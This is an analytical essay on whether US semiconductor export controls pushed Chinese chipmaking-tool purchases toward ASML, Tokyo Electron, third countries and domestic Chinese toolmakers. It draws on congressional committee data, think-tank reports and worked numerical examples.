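Toolmakers in late 2026 are close to the full-capacity case. ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter and said its planned capacity would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028 (Nordqvist 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). Tokyo Electron expects its annual operating profit to grow by nearly 90% (Chiang 2026, *TEL sees 90% profit surge as AI chip demand stays strong*). Some executives had long expected other buyers to make up for lost sales to China. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief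 executive, said that if China were shut out, "the fabs would be built somewhere else", and that this would not change the outlook for 2030 much.

The investment bank JPMorgan's estimate of what the MATCH Act would cost ASML fits this to some extent. The bank thinks ASML's revenue could be 10% lower than projected if the bill passes, which is only half of China's share of sales (Pascoe, 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales is at risk, most of what ASML sells in China. The gap between the two estimates would make sense if other customers bought many of the machines that would have gone to China, although JPMorgan may also expect some Chinese sales to continue despite the law.

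ASML's own forecasts, however, don't suggest that buyers elsewhere are crowding China out. Between January and October, ASML raised its forecast for total sales by more than a fifth and kept China's share at about 20%, so its expected China sales rose from about €7.3 billion to €8.9 billion during a worldwide shortage. The true increase could be much smaller, because "about 20%" is rounded, but crowding out should have lowered China's share. One reason it didn't may be that ASML doesn't want to lose the whole Chinese market, which it may need when the boom ends, even when its factories are full and a single Chinese order matters less. ASML also can't redirect contracts to service machines already in China, though it can send a new immersion machine to Taiwan instead. In JPMorgan's worst case, the MATCH Act would cut ASML's revenue from servicing existing immersion machines by up to half.

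The part of the prediction about penalties has better support so far, because exporters with a lot of Western business were more careful when selling to Russia. If ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to the buyers named in a threat fell before any law took effect, that would be good evidence that the prediction holds for these two firms too. The size of the threat needed will depend on the market for AI chips. If spending on AI chips fell and the factories had idle capacity again, the firm in the example would accept a 10% chance of the penalty, up from 1% now.

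## Have Dutch and Japanese toolmakers taken sales that American controls closed off?

Tokyo Electron has probably won some Chinese orders that American rules took away from Lam Research and Applied Materials, but the public figures can't show how many. The best evidence comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which obtained sales data from all five big toolmakers. It found that the American companies' sales to restricted Chinese buyers fell between 2022 and 2024 while the foreign companies' sales more than tripled. Much of this difference comes from ASML's lithography machines, which have no American competitor, and from the way the committee counted restricted buyers.

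### Where the rules differ

The United States restricts sales of chipmaking tools by type of tool and by buyer. Its country-wide controls cover more than three dozen types of tool that factories need only for advanced chips. An American company also needs a licence to sell any tool, however old, to a factory that makes advanced chips or to most companies on the Entity List. Americans need a licence to service machines in those advanced factories too. According to McGuire's testimony to Congress, American companies responded by ending all maintenance at those factories, including remote support.

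Dutch and Japanese country-wide controls closely resemble the American ones, but the two governments have adopted few of the other American controls. The table simplifies McGuire's and the committee's accounts.

| | American companies | Dutch and Japanese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Tools needed only for advanced chips, any buyer in China | Need a licence, which officials usually refuse | Need a licence |
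| Other tools, for factories that make advanced chips | Need a licence | Can mostly sell, though some tools need a licence |
| Servicing machines in those factories | Need a licence | Can mostly continue |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Need a licence in most cases | Can sell, except parts designed for tools under country-wide control |

The gap is partly legal. EU countries have no export controls aimed at particular buyers and would have to use sanctions law to single one out, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. Japan has a list of restricted buyers, but it covers only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. CSIS knew of no ally that had publicly imposed American-style controls on Chinese chip companies, but McGuire and the committee both say the Dutch and Japanese governments keep some tools from some factories. Both accounts could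 be right if officials refuse individual licences without publishing a list of names.

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan may decide license applications differently even when they control the same tools. American officials start from a presumption of denial, but Japanese officials would not, according to a July 2023 Reuters report cited by CSIS. When CSIS compared the rules in *Balancing the Ledger*, neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rules named China as a country of concern.

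The allied rules also started later than the American ones, which took effect in October 2022. Japan's followed in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September. For most of a year, Dutch and Japanese companies could sell China the same kinds of tool that American companies could not. China's imports of chipmaking tools rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites, and most of these imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. The delay was a good opportunity for backfilling, but Chinese factories also knew that the Dutch and Japanese rules were coming and had good reason to stock up on tools they would have bought from those countries anyway.

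American rules have applied to a few sales by foreign companies. From late 2023 ASML needed an American licence to send its NXT:1980i machine to SMIC's 7 nm production lines, but in September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of that machine. The widened foreign direct product rule could cover nearly every other such sale, but it exempts the Netherlands, Japan and 31 other countries. Until December 2024, McGuire says, overseas subsidiaries of American and allied firms could also sell certain equipment to certain factories on the Entity List without a licence. So for most of the period that the committee studied, the rules did not fully close these factories to American companies.

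### Sales to restricted buyers

The committee counted a Chinese company as restricted if it, a parent or an affiliate was on any of three American lists. Of these, only the Entity List triggers export licence requirements. The Treasury's list limits investment, and the Defense Department's names companies with military links. An American toolmaker may not need a licence to supply a company that is only on the Treasury or Defense Department list, so American rules did not necessarily close off every sale to a restricted buyer.

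The table gives sales to buyers that were already restricted when they bought the tools. The 2022 figures are calculated from the changes the committee reports.

| Toolmakers | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together | About $1.8 billion | $0.79 billion |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron together | Less than $1.4 billion | $4.21 billion |

Of the $4.21 billion, ASML sold $2.98 billion and Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion. Restricted buyers provided 9% of the two companies' worldwide revenue in 2024. For the American companies, the proportion fell from 3.4% in 2022 to 1.5% in 2024. Lam depended on these buyers more than the other two American companies did, getting 7.5% of its revenue from them in 2023 and about 3% in 2024.

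Pengxinwei (PXW), a Shenzhen chipmaker in Huawei's network, fits the idea of backfilling especially well. The United States restricted it in December 2022. Between 2022 and 2024 it was among the 30 largest Chinese customers of both ASML and Tokyo Electron, but not among those of any American toolmaker. A new factory needs etching and deposition tools, so it is reasonable to suspect that Tokyo Electron supplied some that Lam or Applied Materials would otherwise have sold. But the committee doesn't say which tools PXW bought.

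The committee concludes only that American controls seem to have created an uneven playing field. McGuire says that allied firms "have backfilled U.S. controls at several advanced facilities". As evidence, he says that ASML and Tokyo Electron's revenue from restricted buyers more than tripled while their overall revenue from China grew by only 50%. This misreads the committee, which reported that restricted buyers' *share* of the two companies' China revenue grew by 50%. If sales to restricted buyers more than tripled and their share grew by half, total China revenue must have more than doubled, so McGuire overstates the shift towards restricted buyers.

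### Growth, market share and product mix

Suppose, as an invented example, that a market grows from $10 billion to $16 billion and one supplier's sales rise from $3 billion to $6 billion. The supplier started with 30% of the market. If it had kept that share, it would have sold $4.8 billion, so market growth explains $1.8 billion of the increase. The other $1.2 billion comes from the rise in its share to 37.5%, and only this part suggests that the supplier took business from competitors.

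Even the $1.2 billion could come entirely from a change in what customers buy. Suppose customers initially buy $5 billion of lithography machines and $5 billion of etching tools, and the supplier makes 60% of the lithography machines and no etching tools. Lithography purchases then double to $10 billion, while etching purchases rise to $6 billion. The supplier still makes 60% of the lithography machines, so its sales rise from $3 billion to $6 billion. Its share of the whole market rises from 30% to 37.5%, although its share of each product hasn't changed.

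According to the committee's figures, ASML and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted buyers rose by at least $2.8 billion between 2022 and 2024. If these buyers had kept their 2022 share of the two companies' China revenue, they would have bought about $2.8 billion of tools in 2024 instead of $4.2 billion. As a rough estimate, then, growth in the two companies' China business accounts for at least $1.4 billion of the increase, and the restricted buyers' larger share of that business accounts for the other $1.4 billion.

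### The list of restricted buyers grew too

Some of that shift is an artifact of how the committee counts sales. Its main count includes a sale only if the buyer was already restricted, and the United States kept restricting more buyers. The memory maker YMTC, for example, was added to the Entity List in December 2022. If a Japanese company sold YMTC $300 million of tools every year, almost none of its 2022 sales would count but all of its 2023 sales would. Its recorded sales to restricted buyers would rise by nearly $300 million even though its actual sales hadn't changed. Continuing to supply YMTC may well undermine American policy, but it is backfilling only if the Japanese company also takes orders that would have gone to American companies.

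The committee also counted sales to a fixed list of buyers, those restricted as of February 2025. In 2024 these buyers accounted for nearly the same share of worldwide revenue at the American companies Lam and KLA (20%) as at the foreign companies ASML and Tokyo Electron (19%). The committee left out Applied Materials, which had supplied its data on a different basis. Lam and KLA could sell to many of the listed buyers because the United States did not restrict those buyers until December 2024 or later.

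Lam's figures suggest that an American company may sometimes make up for lost sales by selling to other Chinese factories, rather than lose the business to a Japanese rival. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to buyers that were already restricted fell by about $900 million, but its sales to all buyers on the fixed list rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that new Chinese companies were buying from Lam in place of the restricted ones.

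A footnote in the committee's report may contain better evidence of backfilling than the headline figures, but it conflicts with the main text. It gives the change in sales since 2022 on two counts, one using a fixed list of buyers and the other using each buyer's status at the time. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales increased greatly on both counts, while American sales fell on one and grew by a total of 16% on the other. The footnote assigns the fall to the fixed list, but the main text reports a 56% fall on the count that uses each buyer's status at the time, so the footnote has probably swapped the two. If the 16% does belong to the fixed list, American sales to these buyers grew by only that much during two years in which China's purchases from the five companies rose by 66%. That would mean the American companies lost market share at these factories, and the addition of buyers to the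 list could not explain the loss.

### Which tools could replace American ones?

ASML made 71% of the two foreign companies' sales to restricted buyers in 2024. Very little of this trade can be backfilling, because ASML competes with American companies only in some smaller product lines. China bought 90 of its immersion machines that year, according to McGuire, compared with between 15 and 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) may be right to call these purchases an urgent matter for American national security because Huawei could use the machines to make AI chips at scale.

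Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion is more relevant. Some of it probably came from machines for coating and developing wafers, which factories use alongside lithography machines, so ASML's boom likely brought Tokyo Electron extra orders too. If Tokyo Electron's share of the $1.4 billion shift towards restricted buyers matched its share of total sales to them, its part of the shift was about $400 million. This is only a guess, and it still includes the effect of the growing list. Even the full $1.23 billion is about 3% of what China spent with the five toolmakers in 2024.

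But the committee's data could also miss a lot of backfilling, because they leave out smaller companies that compete directly with American ones. The table gives examples from *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a November 2024 CSIS report by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, with lithography added for comparison.

| Type of tool | Some American suppliers | Some Dutch and Japanese suppliers |
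|---|---|---|
| Etching | Lam, Applied Materials | Tokyo Electron, Hitachi, Screen |
| Deposition, one layer of atoms at a time | Lam | ASM International, Kokusai, Tokyo Electron |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials, Onto Innovation | Lasertec, Rigaku, Screen |
| Testing | Teradyne, Cohu | Advantest, Tesec |
| Lithography | None | ASML, Canon, Nikon |

ASM International, a Dutch company separate from ASML, has over half of the world market for the most important kind of atomic-layer deposition tool. American toolmakers complained early on that ASM International and Tokyo Electron would gain from the controls, according to SemiAnalysis. Advantest may also have gained, since its sales to China have recently grown while Tokyo Electron's have fallen. But growth in AI chips, which need a lot of testing, could easily explain Advantest's increase.

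Foreign suppliers may find it even easier to replace American parts than whole American machines. The United States has put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List, which stops American companies from selling them parts without a licence, but Japanese companies can still sell them parts. Toolmakers often design their machines to take parts from several competing suppliers, McGuire notes, so a Chinese toolmaker may be able to switch to a Japanese part without much redesign. The committee's sales figures don't cover this trade.

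### What American toolmakers report

Several American toolmakers told Reinsch and colleagues that they had rapidly lost market share to companies from third countries after the controls began. Some foreign suppliers had warned Chinese customers that future American rules would make American tools risky to buy. One person in the industry said that a Japanese toolmaker was removing American components from its products and advertising the products as beyond the reach of American rules. Removing these components can help a tool avoid licensing, because a foreign-made tool can need an American licence if controlled American parts exceed a set proportion of its value, usually 10% or 25%.

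Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the report, which is a reason for caution because both would benefit if Washington loosened its controls or made foreign companies follow them. But an investor in YMTC described the same behaviour to the Financial Times in April 2024, saying the company would use Chinese equipment if it could, then try countries other than the United States, and otherwise develop the equipment with a supplier. Chinese factories apparently make such choices even for tools that no American rule covers.

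Reinsch and colleagues acknowledge that there isn't enough public data to say how common this is. They report that Japanese exports of chipmaking tools to China grew by 82% in the year to the first quarter of 2024. In that quarter, China provided 45% of the major Western toolmakers' revenue, nearly double its share a year before. Unless those companies' total revenue had changed a lot, their sales to China had almost doubled too, so the 82% rise doesn't suggest that Japan was gaining on its competitors.

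An April 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that after the United States restricted a Chinese semiconductor company, non-American firms that sold to it had higher revenues and profits, while the affected American suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6%. The study included foreign firms that American rules may also have restricted, which would make any foreign gain harder to detect. It is better evidence than interviews, and it supports the general claim that foreign suppliers benefit. But the suppliers were not all toolmakers, and their higher revenue could have come from growth in the Chinese market as well as from orders that Americans lost.

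### American companies still grew quickly in China

Gregory Allen comes closer to the opposite conclusion in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, also from November 2024. Using company accounts, he found that the three big American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. The same was broadly true of ASML and of the two largest Japanese companies, Tokyo Electron and Advantest. Allen thinks this was probably because Chinese factories bought early, expecting tighter controls. American and foreign toolmakers also depended on China to a similar degree in 2024. It provided 44% of Tokyo Electron's sales, 42% of Lam's, 41% of KLA's, and 36% of both ASML's and Applied Materials', according to TrendForce (2025).

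These figures show that the controls didn't shut American companies out of China. The companies could still have lost market share there, even if their sales grew faster in China than elsewhere, because competitors' sales in China could have grown faster still. The committee's data suggest that this happened. ASML and Tokyo Electron's China revenue more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, to about $17 billion. Since the total for all five companies rose by 66%, to $38 billion, the American companies' China revenue grew by at most about 45%. The two foreign companies' share of the total rose from at most about 37% to about 45%. As in the invented example, some or all of this change could come from China's greater spending on lithography.

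Customs records would exaggerate American losses, because American companies now ship many of their tools to China from factories abroad. Allen estimates that the big three's sales to China were 1.1 times US exports of chipmaking tools to China in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024. In 2025 China's direct imports of these tools from the United States fell to an eight-year low, while imports from Singapore rose by more than 17% to $5.7 billion and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion (*China Loads Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia*, a Nikkei Asia analysis).

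### Did the 2024 listings bring a surge?

In December 2024 the United States listed SwaySure and several other large customers of all five toolmakers. This probably closed off far more American business than the earlier listings. In fiscal 2024 Lam alone sold more than $3 billion of tools to companies that were not restricted then but were by February 2025. Some sales to these companies may have remained legal, since the count includes companies on the Treasury and Defense Department lists. Tokyo Electron already supplied many of the same factories, so if backfilling were easy, its sales to restricted buyers should have risen sharply in 2025.

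The first figures don't show that they have. ASML and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted buyers up to March or April 2025 were slightly below the 2024 rate, but above the 2022 rate. If the committee counted the newly listed companies, as its definition implies, the longer list alone should have raised the figure. The committee suggests that the two companies may have paused while they adjusted to the new listings, delayed some sales until later in the year, or begun a lasting change. Chinese factories may also have been buying less, since China's share of ASML's revenue fell from 36% in 2024 to 24% in the first quarter of 2025.

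Later figures cover all Chinese buyers, but they also don't suggest large-scale backfilling. China still provided 43% of Lam's revenue in July–September 2025, well after the listings, while its share of Tokyo Electron's revenue fell to 27% by early 2026. If Tokyo Electron had taken over much of Lam's Chinese business, China's share would probably have fallen at Lam and risen at Tokyo Electron. Tokyo Electron could still have gained sales at the listed factories and lost more elsewhere to Chinese toolmakers.

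### How the companies and governments have replied

All five toolmakers told the committee that they complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so, and the committee alleged no violations. Some also said their China sales surged because customers elsewhere cut spending in 2023, so they filled orders from China that had been waiting since 2021 and 2022. This is a reasonable explanation for part of the overall increase. If a Chinese factory ordered a Japanese tool in 2021 and received it in 2023, American rules didn't cause the sale. But American companies had old orders too, and the rules may have stopped them from delivering some of these. It would be backfilling if a factory then cancelled an American order and bought a Japanese tool instead.

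Mark Dougherty, the president of Tokyo Electron's American business, told Reuters that the industry's sales to China had begun to decline in 2025, partly because of new regulations. He welcomed more coordination between the American and Japanese governments. ASML told the committee that making 3–5 nm chips with its older machines would give a yield "that would likely be economically unjustifiable". That may reduce the danger from its sales, but SMIC already uses the older machines to make 7 nm chips.

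In spring 2024, Washington was pressing the Dutch government to stop ASML from servicing machines in China and had reportedly asked Japan to widen its controls (Fortune 2024). Dutch and Japanese rules still differed from American ones in April 2026, when members of Congress introduced a bill to put ASML and Tokyo Electron under the same restrictions as American companies (Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026)).

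The Dutch government's objections are about who decides Dutch export controls. In Beijing on 25 November 2026, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, according to People's Daily Online. A week later, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and said he would raise it with the Americans at the G20 summit in Miami (Chen (2026), in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*). A government could object in this way whether or not its companies had gained from American controls, so the objections are weak evidence either way about backfilling.

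### Data that could separate the explanations

A good test would follow one type of tool and compare factories that the United States had listed with similar ones that it had not. For etching tools, the calculation could be:

backfilling effect = change in Tokyo Electron's share at listed factories − change in its share at unlisted factories

In an invented example, Tokyo Electron's share of etching tool purchases rises from 20% to 35% at listed factories and from 20% to 26% at unlisted ones. The listings would explain about 9 percentage points of the increase at the listed factories. If those factories spent $1 billion on etching tools, that would be $90 million of backfilling. Using shares removes the effect of market growth, and looking at one type of tool removes most of the effect of product mix. Researchers would also have to keep the list of factories fixed and date each sale by when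 the factory ordered the tool, so that tools ordered before the listings didn't count.

The test's main weakness is that unlisted factories may also avoid American tools because they fear being listed next. If so, American policy would also have caused some of the 6-point rise at unlisted factories, and the test would understate the policy's effect. One way to check could be to see whether the unlisted factories with the closest ties to listed companies switched first.

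The toolmakers have most of this information. Reinsch and colleagues propose that the Commerce Department survey American toolmakers on the share of Chinese tenders they win compared with Chinese and third-country suppliers. Knowing who bid, which bidders the rules excluded and who won would be even more useful. For each licence it has refused, the department could also try to find out whether the factory bought a foreign tool of the same type, bought a Chinese one or went without. This would probably miss many lost sales, because a company that expects a refusal may never apply.

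## Could suppliers outside the alliance, or China's own toolmakers, replace what is withheld?

No country outside the United States, the Netherlands and Japan has companies that could equip an advanced chip factory, though several have firms that make some of the machines. Most of those countries are American partners. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributed 39% of the value of the world's semiconductor supply chain to American firms and another 53% to firms in Japan, Europe, Taiwan and South Korea (CSET 2021). That leaves 8% for everyone else, including China. China's own toolmakers are harder to restrain, because no agreement among allies binds them and their government subsidises their growth.

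### Suppliers in other countries

The table draws mainly on the survey of tool types by Reinsch and colleagues, and leaves out Chinese firms.

| Type of tool | Notable makers outside the three countries | What they can't replace |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | None with a commercially viable machine | Machines from ASML, Canon and Nikon |
| Etching | SEMES (South Korea), in wet etching | Dry etching tools |
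| Epitaxy, which grows a near-perfect crystal layer on the wafer | Aixtron (Germany) | Most other deposition tools |
| Deposition, one layer of atoms at a time | None among the leading suppliers | Tools from ASM International, Kokusai, Tokyo Electron and Lam |
| Inspection and measurement | Zeiss and Bruker (Germany), and an Israeli firm in packaging inspection | The full American range |

Wet etching uses liquid chemicals and is cheap, so factories often use it to clean wafers. The fine circuits on advanced chips need dry etching, which uses gases. A Korean supplier of wet etching tools could take some cleaning business from an American or Japanese company, but its tools could not replace the dry etching tools that a factory could no longer buy.

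Backfilling is more likely in packaging inspection. One American and one Israeli firm dominate the market for tools that inspect chips packaged while still on the wafer, so if American rules stop the American firm from selling, buyers can turn to the Israeli one. The widened foreign direct product rule partly addresses this, since it covers some tools made in Israel.

Some of these countries are better able to block a sale than to supply a substitute for the withheld tool. Germany has no company that could build a lithography machine in ASML's place, but it could cut off the lenses and mirrors that ASML depends on.

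### Why one missing machine can limit a whole factory

A chip factory contains about 1,200 tools on average, according to Reinsch and colleagues, and every wafer has to pass through all the main types. The tools are complements, meaning that each is worth little without the others. In the simplest case,

factory output = the smallest of the capacities of its steps.

A factory with enough etching, deposition and cleaning tools for 50,000 wafers a month, but only enough lithography machines for 10,000, can make only 10,000. If a new supplier doubled the factory's etching tools, its output would stay the same. So a third country could replace nearly everything that a sender withholds without adding to the target's output.

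Slightly inferior tools also do more damage than one might expect, because errors accumulate. Suppose a chip goes through 500 steps, and each step leaves 99.9% of chips undamaged. About 61% of the chips survive to the end. If the factory uses a substitute tool for 100 of those steps, and the substitute leaves 99.8% undamaged, only about 55% survive. With worse tools at all 500 steps, the figure is 37%. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that errors at different steps are unrelated.)

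The rule about the smallest capacity is a bit too strict. Multipatterning on an older machine takes extra deposition and etching between passes, so good etching tools can partly make up for poor lithography, though each chip costs more. Chinese factories already own many immersion machines, and some have turned to independent engineers and grey-market parts to keep them running, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

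### Machines shipped from Singapore and Malaysia

Customs data seem to show two new suppliers outside the alliance, Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, Malaysia's shipments equaled about 7% of China's total spending on chipmaking tools, and Singapore's about 12%. Malaysia's shipments had more than doubled in a year, so under Early's 5% threshold Malaysia would probably count as a sanctions buster for this one product.

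But American companies make most of the machines. In Nikkei Asia's analysis, which KrASIA republished, Charles Shi of the investment bank Needham attributes the rise mainly to factories that American toolmakers have built in the region. Lam is expanding in Malaysia, and Applied Materials and KLA both manufacture in Singapore. The three companies earned nearly $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025. China's imports from Singapore and Malaysia, together with those directly from the United States (about $2 billion), totaled only about $11 billion. Even if all those machines were American, that would leave roughly $8 billion of the companies' revenue unexplained. Some of it is payment for servicing, which isn't counted in machine imports, and some is for machines from plants elsewhere.

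Shi says the companies moved production because they needed more capacity than their American plants could provide. But industry sources told Gregory Allen of CSIS that the companies were originally trying to avoid export controls by legal means. In 2020 the head of KLA told investors that new rules would affect tools made in California, and mentioned that the company also had plants in Israel and Singapore. Allen's sources say Chinese buyers have since given toolmakers another reason to move, because they have begun to require that toolmakers ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of the supply chain.

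CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* warned that ordinary controls imposed by the United States alone wouldn't stop American firms from supplying China from plants abroad. The October 2022 rules closed much of that gap for advanced tools by covering foreign-made goods and the work of American citizens. A machine shipped from Malaysia today may therefore be an old type that no rule restricts, or one that Washington has licensed.

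The customs figures don't rule out illegal diversion through Singapore or Malaysia. To detect such diversion, an investigator would need to know what each machine was, which factory received it and whether the seller had a licence.

### Applied Materials and South Korea

The Applied Materials shipments would also have looked like third-country trade in customs statistics, because the machines reached China from South Korea. The *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, lists 56 violations, of which 54 were completed shipments of ion implanters to SMIC and two were attempts. According to the order, the company's trade staff had wrongly concluded that these shipments needed no American licence.

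SMIC bought 180 tools from Applied Materials between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion. After the United States put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, Applied Materials waited for licences and worried that SMIC would buy elsewhere. Losing the ion implanter sales would have cost it $112–150 million of revenue a year, and losing SMIC altogether more than $1 billion a year. It knew that foreign competitors could quickly make most of what it sold to SMIC. In January 2021 a manager wrote that "SMIC has several of our competitors knocking on their door".

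This is some of the better evidence that foreign toolmakers tried to take orders that American rules had blocked, because the manager was writing to colleagues. American companies that complain to Washington about lost sales usually want the rules changed. The manager may still have exaggerated the threat to hurry the shipments along, and BIS doesn't name the competitors or show that they would have won the orders.

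Applied Materials admitted the conduct. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the penalty of about $252 million was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. The company must also complete two audits of its compliance on sales to China. BIS imposed a three-year ban on its exports but suspended it, and will waive it if the company pays and completes the audits. The compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer work there.

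If Applied Materials kept 40% of the sale price as profit, as in the earlier invented example, it made about $50 million on the $126 million of equipment. A fine of five times that profit would make such sales unprofitable if the chance of being caught was above 20%. But a company that fears losing $1 billion of business a year might accept a much higher chance of being caught. The suspended ban is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine, since about 90% of the company's revenue came from abroad.

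### What Chinese toolmakers can make

Chinese factories bought 35% of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to figures from China's semiconductor industry association reported by Tom's Hardware. The government's target was 30%.

| Type of tool | Domestic share of Chinese purchases, 2025 | Some Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|
| Etching and deposition | Over 40% | Naura, AMEC, Piotech |
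| Inspection and measurement | 25% | Jingce, Raintree |
| Lithography | 18% | SMEE |

China's toolmakers have grown quickly. Naura, which makes both etching and deposition tools, had revenue of 27.1 billion yuan ($4 billion) in the first nine months of 2025, up from 6.05 billion in all of 2020. Piotech's revenue grew thirteenfold in five years.

But 35% looks too high as a share of spending. China spent about $49 billion on tools in 2025, so a 35% share would mean Chinese firms sold about $17 billion of them. Naura was on course for a little over $5 billion that year, including equipment for making solar panels and batteries. The remaining $12 billion would have to come from mostly much smaller companies. The association may count machines instead of money, or leave some kinds of equipment out of the total. Measured by value, Allen put the domestic share at 9.6% in 2023, while the research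 firm Bernstein estimated 15%, so different methods can give quite different results.

A high share doesn't prove that Chinese tools are as good as foreign ones either. In late 2024 Allen found that Chinese factories used them almost entirely for older chips. Since the end of 2025 the government has required factories to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, so some will have bought Chinese tools because they had to. Chinese toolmakers also seem to be undercutting one another, and Shi sees signs that their profit margins are shrinking. In March 2026 the heads of Naura and the memory maker YMTC joined a co-founder of SMIC in calling the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

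China's toolmakers are weakest in lithography, where most of that 18% is machines for older chips and for packaging. California Insider's *China Faces Critical Chokepoint in Advanced Chipmaking Tools* quotes CSET's researchers as finding a "near-zero gain" for China in the world lithography market between 2019 and 2024. This weakness matters more than the average because a factory needs every type of tool. Even if it could buy all its etching and deposition tools in China, it would still need lithography machines from ASML.

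### Chinese immersion machines in late 2026

China has built immersion machines, but only a few. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported this in July 2026. A day later, Reuters identified the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that has absorbed teams from SMEE and from a start-up linked to Huawei (Potkin, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*). It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. Potkin's source said the machines needed further testing and were far from matching ASML's. By the end of July, the first five had gone to factories for testing, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

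The machines reportedly print 28 nm features in one pass and could reach 7 nm with several passes. Aishengna has not published their speed or how accurately they align successive layers, both of which help determine whether a factory can use a machine for mass production. ASML's best immersion machine processes 330 wafers an hour and aligns layers to within 2.5 nm. The Financial Times compared a Chinese prototype that SMIC began testing in 2025 with a model ASML introduced in 2008.

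Even if the machines work, 20 a year is a small number. If each processed half as many wafers as an ASML machine, which is only a guess, Aishengna's whole output in 2027 would replace about 11% of the capacity of the 90 immersion machines China bought from ASML in 2024.

The machines also depend on Japan for many critical components, and Tom's Hardware attributes the limit of five machines in 2026 to delays in supplying those parts. In November SMEE showed new lithography machines and said that over 90% of the key components in those used to make wafers were Chinese (DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026)). Even if that is true, the rest may include the parts that are hardest to replace, such as the lens, without which the machine can't work. Materials are another constraint, as Chinese suppliers have under 1% of the market for the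 light-sensitive coating that immersion machines need, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

A month before the news, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would make immersion machines on a commercial scale only in the mid-2030s. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article from ChinaTechNews.com, treats the news as an embarrassment for that forecast. Five machines under test make an earlier date more likely, but they don't refute a prediction about commercial scale. Stronger evidence against the forecast would be published yields from a Chinese factory that uses the machines in production, or delivery of close to 20 machines in 2027.

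Chinese EUV machines are further off. Tom's Hardware reported that a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory had been producing EUV light since early 2025 but had not printed a wafer. One of the Chinese teams working on the light source has reached about 100 watts, compared with about 600 in ASML's production machines. The Chinese government wants working chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

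### Do the controls speed this up?

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would make China develop competing technology faster, according to Zhang. Dassen also thought it might speed up illegal copying of Western technology. He said the bill would restrict machines that are already eleven years old and that trying to stop China's progress this way was unrealistic (Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026)). His argument deserves an answer, even though he has an obvious reason to oppose a bill that would cost ASML sales.

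Reinsch and colleagues make a similar case about American tools. They distinguish two Chinese responses to controls. In "design-out", a factory replaces American tools with comparable Chinese or third-country ones. In "design-around", Chinese firms develop a different technology that makes the restricted tool unnecessary. CSET plausibly adds that Chinese factories that can't buy the best foreign tools have more reason to buy domestic ones and help develop them. A new toolmaker needs customers who will put up with its early failures, and before the controls Chinese factories had little reason to do so.

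Allen replies that China wanted to replace foreign tools long before the controls. A 2006 national plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. A 2015 government roadmap set targets for domestic supply of 50% by 2020 for equipment used in 90–32 nm processes and 30% by 2025 for 20–14 nm. It also called for domestic immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. Research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers was growing very quickly before the controls and grew a little more slowly after 2021. China also came to dominate solar panels, and the machines for making them, without American controls pushing it to do so.

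These early plans show that the controls didn't create the policy, but not that it would have moved as fast without them. Allen accepts that controls increased China's desire for domestic tools, and dates the change to April 2018, when the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American chips. A year later, YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology from YMTC's supply chain, although no significant control applied to the company at the time. Reinsch concedes in CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* that the controls didn't change China's policy, but says they "no doubt accelerated China's efforts".

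So the disagreement is about results. Controls give Chinese toolmakers more customers and more state money, but they also take away foreign parts and expertise. Until October 2022, American firms could generally sell critical components and expert advice to Chinese toolmakers, and foreign toolmakers trained staff at Chinese factories to get the most out of their machines. The slower growth in research spending could mean that this loss hurt Chinese toolmakers. Allen notes that it could also mean Chinese factories were stockpiling foreign tools and temporarily bought fewer domestic ones.

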